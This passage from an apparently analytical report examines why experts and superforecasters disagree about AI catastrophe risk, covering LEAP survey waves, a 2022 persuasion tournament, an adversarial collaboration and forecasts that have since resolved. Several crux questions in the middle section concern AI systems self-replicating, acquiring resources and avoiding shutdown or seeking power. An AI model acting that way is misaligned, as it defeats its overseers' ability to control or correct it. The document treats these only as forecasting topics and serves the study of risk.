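In LEAP's ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Respondents gave estimates for two scenarios of progress by 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

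| Catastrophe caused by AI before the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's account of the wave gives medians for this question but no quartiles, so we can't tell how widely the panel's answers were spread. A median of 10% could come from a panel where everyone says 10%, or from one where two-fifths say 1%, two-fifths say 50% and the rest say 10%.

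The 49/51 split can't fill this gap because it comes only from questions about quantities, and the arithmetic is different for yes/no questions. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. If the four quarters of the panel had averaged 15%, 45%, 70% and 90%, disagreement would still make up only about 32% of the variance. On a panel with a mean of 10%, disagreement would make up 51% of the variance only if the answers were extremely split, such as 18% of the members saying 56% and everyone else saying zero.

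Conditional forecasts can separate disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its danger. Suppose two people accept the median risks by 2100 of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 80%. If we ignore intermediate scenarios, their overall estimates are 3.6% and 8.4%. Evidence about the pace of AI development could close that gap.

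Now suppose two people both give rapid progress a 50% chance and think it multiplies the risk by five, but one puts the risk at 0.2% without rapid progress and 1% with it, while the other puts it at 8% and 40%. Their overall estimates are 0.6% and 24%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the gap between them widens from about 23 points to 39. Forecasts without conditions would have shown only that the two people in each pair disagreed.

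Two people who accepted both medians could differ by at most 8 points in their overall estimates, even if one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. That survey asked a different group about a different outcome, but the contrast suggests disagreement about progress before 2030 explains only a small part of the spread in estimates. The weak correlation between expected dates and risk at the summit on existential security also suggests this. Disagreement about speed after 2030 could still matter, since AI might advance slowly until then and rapidly afterwards.

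Karger and colleagues measured this division for economic forecasts. They asked each person for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for forecasts of the US economy in each case. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how soon it would arrive. The economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts assuming rapid progress were more spread out. A panel can therefore seem to agree because most members think the disputed scenario is unlikely. Nobody has published the same breakdown for LEAP's catastrophe forecasts.

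In their wave nine explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The disagreement about danger may depend partly on how governments would respond to such an event.

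The difference between the two columns of medians does not isolate the effect of slowing AI. A world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition, and respondents may have taken that into account. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the comparison partially identifies the added risk.

### Forecasts of what other panellists will say

Combining the conditional risks into an overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario. The question in LEAP's first wave was instead what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which the first release of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

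Commenters on the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), objected that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. One compared it to predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute agreed and reworded the post, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose rapid progress.

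The size of the error depends on how reliable an expert expects the panel to be. Let p be the expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

An answer of 23% means p = 23% only if the expert expects a unanimous and correct panel. If a is 90% and b is 10%, the same answer means p is about 16%. If a is 60% and b is 20%, it means p is 7.5%. LEAP didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can calculate p from the answers. Some panellists may also have misread the question as a request for a probability, and the same misreading appears in the paper.

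Such answers are especially unhelpful for finding how opinion is distributed. An expert who expects a divided panel, with 23% choosing "rapid", gives the same answer as one who expects a united panel and sees a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid". The format also makes people look much less divided about the event than they are. If a is 80% and b is 20%, people who give the event probabilities of 5% and 95% should answer 23% and 77%.

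The institute used this format because it pays prizes for accuracy, and a later vote of the panel gives it something to score forecasts against when a question has no objective answer. Its scoring of single estimates rewards people for giving their average expectation, so the formula above describes the best answer. But the institute can score forecasts of the vote and still ask the direct question. Karger and colleagues asked for scenario probabilities directly.

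A question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, is less ambiguous. Experts estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI here as a commercial system that meets set standards of performance and cost. Each answer is a real probability, but of a majority verdict rather than of AGI itself, so someone who expects the panel to judge wrongly should give a different probability for AGI.

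### How far individuals move in nine months

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Respondents assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

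Individuals moved more than these averages suggest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, 74% ended within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. One level separates credit cards from electricity, so about a quarter of the group revised their view of AI substantially. The rises and falls largely cancelled out.

These experts also converged somewhat. The share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The figures exclude everyone who stopped responding, and the number of experts completing the survey had already fallen by 23% between the first and second waves.

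If everyone had interpreted the news in the same way, most people's estimates would have moved in the same direction. Large moves in both directions mean that either people drew different lessons from the same nine months or they can't reproduce their own estimates very precisely. Someone with only a rough sense of AI's impact might answer 7.4 one summer and 8.5 the next spring without having learned anything. In a single wave, this random variation counts as disagreement between people, so part of LEAP's 51% may not be lasting disagreement. Asking the same people again after a few days, before much news could change their minds, would show how large that part is.

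## What happens when opposing forecasters exchange arguments

If two people give different estimates only because each knows something the other doesn't, a full discussion should close the gap. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes a stronger result, which Robert Aumann proved. Rational people who start with the same prior, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality, must have the same estimate. Common knowledge means that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They don't need to share their evidence, because each can treat the other's estimate as evidence.

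A disagreement that remains after months of discussion therefore suggests that people started from different priors, doubt each other's reasoning, or don't update their beliefs as the theorem assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which people who disagreed about AI risk had weeks or months to persuade each other.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists joined the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute, says the tournament had four stages of deliberation and rewarded both persuasive explanations and accurate forecasts. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organizers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gave participants a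 reason to understand their opponents but not to agree with them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

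Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if the participants weighed evidence as Bayesians do, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The overestimates suggest a failure to understand the other side. The contrast between short and long run is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years.

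The medians differed by a factor of eight, but the differences within each group were far larger. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a plot in which AI experts' estimates for extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Most of their estimates for 2100 lay between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Group membership was therefore a poor guide to a person's estimate.

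Among the half of the superforecasters who gave 0.38% or less, some estimates differed by factors of millions, although they look almost the same on a percentage scale. Discussion had failed to produce agreement either within groups or between them.

Some critics of the tournament thought the participants hadn't engaged enough. They pointed out that many had not encountered the arguments about AI before, that few could present the case for concern well, and that discussion faded over the months. The institute designed its second study partly to test these objections.

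### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In this format, opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly, then try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organizers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group's members.

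The sceptics began by reading the main arguments for concern, and most later questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. The two groups debated each other on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

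The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
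| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but debate may explain little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, and the group's median rose while its mean fell. There was no comparison group that followed the news but didn't debate, so it isn't possible to say how much the discussions contributed.

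Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out at least one notable argument from the concerned group, that survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

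By the end, the highest sceptical estimate was still below the lowest concerned one. The organizers had created this apparent polarization by recruiting people from the two ends of the range, so the study can't show how many people hold either view. The sceptics were nearly certain that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A typical concerned participant also thought a catastrophe unlikely, but gave it a 20% chance.

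### A 167-fold difference and 11% of the variance

Because of this asymmetry, disagreement can make up a small share of the variance even when estimates are far apart. Suppose that half of a panel estimates the risk at 0.12% and the other half at 20%. The mean is 10.06%, so the total variance is 0.1006 × 0.8994, or 0.0905. Each estimate is 9.94 percentage points from the mean, so the disagreement term is 0.0994², or 0.0099. Disagreement therefore makes up only 11% of the variance, although one estimate is 167 times the other. The other 89% is within-person uncertainty, nearly all of it from the concerned half, because people who say 20% are much less sure of the outcome than people who say 0.12%.

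The 11% is a poor guide to whether the disagreement matters for a decision. In the earlier example, going ahead with a technology gained 1 if it was safe and lost 19 if it wasn't, so going ahead made sense only if the risk was below 5%. At the panel's mean of 10%, the decision-maker would hold back and get nothing. If a study could show which group was right, and each was equally likely to be, the decision-maker would go ahead half the time, with an expected payoff of 0.98 each time, so the study would be worth 0.49. Knowing for certain whether the technology was safe would be worth 0.90, so settling the disagreement would provide more than half of that benefit.

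The threshold is 25% for someone who loses only 3 if the technology is unsafe. Both groups' estimates are below it, so the same study would be worth nothing to that person. Disagreement makes up 11% of the variance in both cases.

A third decision-maker might be choosing how much to spend on safety. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points if the concerned group is right and by 0.012 points if the sceptics are. The ratio between the estimates is the relevant measure here, because the programme's benefit differs by the same factor of 167.

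People can disagree greatly about a probability and still agree about what to do. Some of the sceptics thought that the gap shouldn't affect policy at all. One told the organizers that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Another said that 1% counted as a high risk among the sceptics.

### How the study scored cruxes

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all the questions had answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". From these estimates, the researchers calculated each person's implied risk if the answer was "no".

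Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question for individuals by what they call its value of information. Unlike the value of information in the earlier examples, this measures how much an answer would change someone's belief, without considering any decision. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a probability is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. For a probability p, entropy is

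H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If c is the chance that the crux resolves "yes", the score is the expected fall in entropy:

score = H(p) − [c × H(p if yes) + (1 − c) × H(p if no)]

In the study's illustration, someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will, by 2030, show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The person would raise the estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of the person's uncertainty, and some of the concerned group's best questions had similar scores. People differed over which questions they found informative, so each person's own favourite scored higher, removing 5.3% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

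Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster in 2030 gave AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance. The concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential risk, which wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of surprising new evidence, although participants might also want to conform.

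Several popular topics had no effect on the median estimate in either group, including faster US economic growth and laws requiring tests before AI systems are released. Some of these low scores may reflect poorly worded questions. For example, both groups cared about whether AI systems would seek power and resources, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behaviour scored zero. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce.

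### How little the best crux would close the gap

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people should be once they know the answer to a question. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could, in the wild, plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the pairs.

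For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the calculation used these estimates.

| Participant | Risk now | Chance of a "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptical) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two participants' forecasts are 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to about 30 points if the answer to the question were "yes" and shrink to 19 if it were "no". The researchers gave "yes" a probability of 22%, based on the geometric mean of the participants' odds, and calculated that the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Applied to the 22.7 points, that is a fall of 1.22 points, to 21.48. But the 5.35% comes from a logarithmic score. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives 21.7 points, a fall of about 1.0.

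Even this small convergence depends on whose probability of a "yes" we use. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer. If we use Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If we use Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks the feared abilities probably won't appear. The expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried after a "no", rather than from both forecasters moving toward each other.

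The answers to other questions would probably move people's estimates further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, falling to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rising to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion in either case. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and Claire thought there was a 1% chance. With the same pooling method, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33, because the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, which would raise Riley's estimate and leave Claire's unchanged.

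One reason single questions have so little effect on the sceptics is mathematical. Someone's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, since a larger chance would push that average above 0.1%. Surprises can still have large effects. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the three abilities, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance.

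Participants also gave forecasts for only one crux at a time, so the study doesn't show whether several surprises together would close more of the gap or largely repeat the same information. Participants may also have imagined different events when reading the same question. A concerned person might picture a model that resists a powerful government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the definition.

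### The groups' long-run expectations

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organizers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. The median chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics.

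The longer period seems to matter more than including less complete disasters. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was still 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups also had very different timelines for what would follow once AI surpassed humans at most mental work. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

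A sceptic who spread a 30% risk evenly over a thousand years would assign only about 2.3 percentage points of it to the years before 2100. Low estimates for this century are therefore compatible with serious long-run concern. But agreement about the next thousand years is hard to interpret because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such a long period, and the list of harms was broad enough that people could have had different disasters in mind.

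### Where published arguments diverge

A very different method gives a similar picture of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) analysed what guests said about AI risk on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

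The models classified 82% of these pairs as reaching incompatible conclusions, so the two sides were usually disputing the same claim. Koçak and colleagues then separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a more basic one were settled. The table compares the kinds of premises the speakers used with the kinds they disagreed on. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
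|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects advanced AI to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many good AI systems could restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves, and argues that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. They also disagree on the factual question of whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to disasters nobody can recover from.

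The small share for values offers some hope that evidence will help. But the study covers arguments on one podcast, whose guests often discuss science and technology. It used language models to recover unstated premises, but a speaker's values may be harder to infer than a claim about how AI works. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. Even when the extraction is accurate, a forecast can be hard to distinguish from a causal belief. For example, "AI will improve gradually" is a forecast, but people usually accept or reject it because of what they think causes progress.

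The five categories also leave out a difference that Rosenberg and colleagues consider important. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Two people could find every premise of an argument plausible and still disagree about how much that kind of argument should change anyone's forecast.

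### One talk and its audience

Arguments change some people's estimates. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. The mean estimate of the risk from largely unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change theirs.

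| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if the talk gave newcomers information that others already had. That could also explain why months of debate had so little effect on the institute's forecasters, many of whom already knew the arguments. But newcomers may simply be easier to persuade, whether or not an argument is sound. There was no comparable talk by a sceptic, which might have lowered the same people's estimates. Some may also have felt pressure to report more concern after a talk that urged it. The result for experts is based on two people.

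The event also created a difference between the estimates of people with different levels of knowledge. Beforehand, estimates were not significantly related to familiarity with the subject. After everyone heard the same case, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more.

### Why the gap persists

Lack of time is the easiest explanation to test, and the evidence is moderately against it. The sceptics spent four months in the tournament and then a median of 80 hours on the collaboration, and they could explain most of their opponents' case. But the concerned participants spent less time with the sceptics' arguments, a median of 31 hours, and some people may need years to absorb an unfamiliar way of thinking.

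Limited changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants described a change in their beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned under which conditions each theory held. Scientists in these projects can often run an experiment together, but the AI forecasters could only exchange arguments and wait for events.

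Selection is probably part of the reason the two sides moved so little. The sceptics qualified for the collaboration because their estimates were still below 1% in the tournament, which had offered rewards for persuading them. Anyone who had already been persuaded would have been less likely to qualify. Many concerned participants studied AI safety professionally, so they had presumably already considered the main objections. A random pair of people who disagree might converge more. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because the tournament did not recruit people for extreme views about AI and its two sides barely moved either.

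The groups also disagreed about who had to prove their case. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that sceptics can appeal to history, in which no technology has wiped out humanity, while concerned people must explain why the future will be different. On this view, the concerned group relies on long arguments because its conclusion requires them, not because its members prefer them. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. An argument's failure to persuade forecasters with strong records is evidence against it.

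History doesn't settle which side has the burden of proof, because the two groups drew on different parts of it. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Each group also thought its opponents' outcome would require a long chain of events. If catastrophe requires six independent failures, each with a one-in-three chance, the risk is 0.14%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to work, each with a 95% chance, the risk is 23%. Every step in both calculations sounds reasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' medians.

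Both kinds of reasoning can go badly wrong. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had an even chance of surviving each of several stages. The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate who passes one is more likely to pass the next. The same mistake could make a sceptic's estimate of AI risk far too low. titotal also imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. A person concerned about AI who avoids very small numbers for the same reason could overestimate the risk by a similar factor.

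Different priors are the explanation that best fits the evidence, if "priors" includes general views about how the world changes and how far to trust theory. They would explain why people who understood each other still disagreed, and why the answers to so few questions about the next several years would narrow their disagreement. But this doesn't explain where the priors came from. They could reflect experience, temperament, the company people keep, or a wish to believe that their work matters.

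If the disagreement comes from different priors, even evidence that both sides interpret in the same way might not resolve it. Suppose everyone accepts that a new finding is 100 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics' estimate rises from 0.12% to 11% and the concerned group's from 20% to 96%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 85. An equally strong finding in the other direction lowers the original estimates to 0.0012% and 0.25%, and the gap almost vanishes. In both cases, the concerned group's odds of catastrophe remain 208 times the sceptics'. To change that ratio, the groups would need evidence about which of them had the better starting point. Most of the study's questions will have answers by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group's accuracy on them should count in favour of its estimate for 2100.

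## What forecasts that have come due say about each side

Many of the people who estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 also made forecasts that can now be checked. If one side has been much more accurate than the other, a decision-maker has a reason to give that side's estimates more than half the weight. Nearly all the results so far concern how fast AI improves, so they are only indirect evidence of how dangerous it is.

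### The tournament's AI questions

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (knowledge of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

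| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups underestimated progress, putting every outcome below 50%. Averaging their Olympiad forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% wouldn't have corrected the error, because any average lies between the two. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse. The geometric mean of the groups' odds gives 4.5%, and extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers that to 1.0%. Pooling did help in the tournament as a whole, where the participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual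 ones. But pooling works by cancelling errors that differ from person to person, and the errors on AI were mostly in the same direction.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts in the field. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. Specialists may therefore tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which could partly explain why the AI experts did better in a field that was moving fast. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual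 forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert in August and September 2025 gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more.

By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to solve two Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI showed in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, which he found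 by working with Anthropic's Claude. Both results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

The table gives Brier scores for the panel's median and quartiles. A Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, so 0 is best and 1 is worst. The table also includes the 40% forecast that Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

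| Probability given for 2030 | Score on the event itself | Score if the official answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (lower quartile) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (upper quartile) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

People who said 10% scored much worse on this event than people who said 50%. But one outcome can't show whether a forecast was foolish or unlucky. If the true chance was below 30%, a forecast of 10% had a better expected score than a forecast of 50%. The developers were surprised too. OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved problems in early September 2026, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

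The last column is there because the question has not officially resolved. Murphy and colleagues require a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. If AI only assisted, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. Mayland points out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and looks for general acceptance among mathematicians before recognizing a solution. It took seven years to do so for the one problem that people had solved earlier. Recognition could therefore come before or after the end of 2030. For LEAP's earlier deadline of 2027, to which the median expert gave a 10% probability, the official answer may well be "no" even though AI solved a problem in 2026.

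Some low forecasters relied on the two-year rule, and they may still be right about the official answer. Others thought that current kinds of AI couldn't do such creative mathematics, and the proofs are evidence against that view. Many high forecasters cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The first solution came slightly later and from a rival, so their forecast was more accurate than the statement they cited for it.

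Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical medians for 2030, 20.4% and 20.5%. This agreement would have been misleading as a sign of accuracy, since two groups that follow the same news can easily make the same mistake. A third group held a similar view in June 2026, when the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Their question was stricter because it required the AI to work independently.

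### Task length at two success rates

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon". A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, LEAP's respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. For the median expert forecast to be right, the record could rise by only about 10% in the rest of the year.

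METR's latest figures make that very unlikely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours is a 50% horizon on a new, harder set of tasks, so comparing it with the forecast of 3.4 hours would exaggerate the error. If the 80% horizon has doubled at the same pace since May, it will be about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the forecast. On the same assumption, it passed eight hours in October 2026, which the median expert expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

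The significance of a fourfold error depends on where it falls on the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length, so a fourfold error for tasks that take hours is a real error about capability. Measurement is also less certain for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a shortage of tasks that the newest models couldn't complete.

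LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). In late 2025, their median forecasts of the best score were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is rough.

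### The record of worried forecasters

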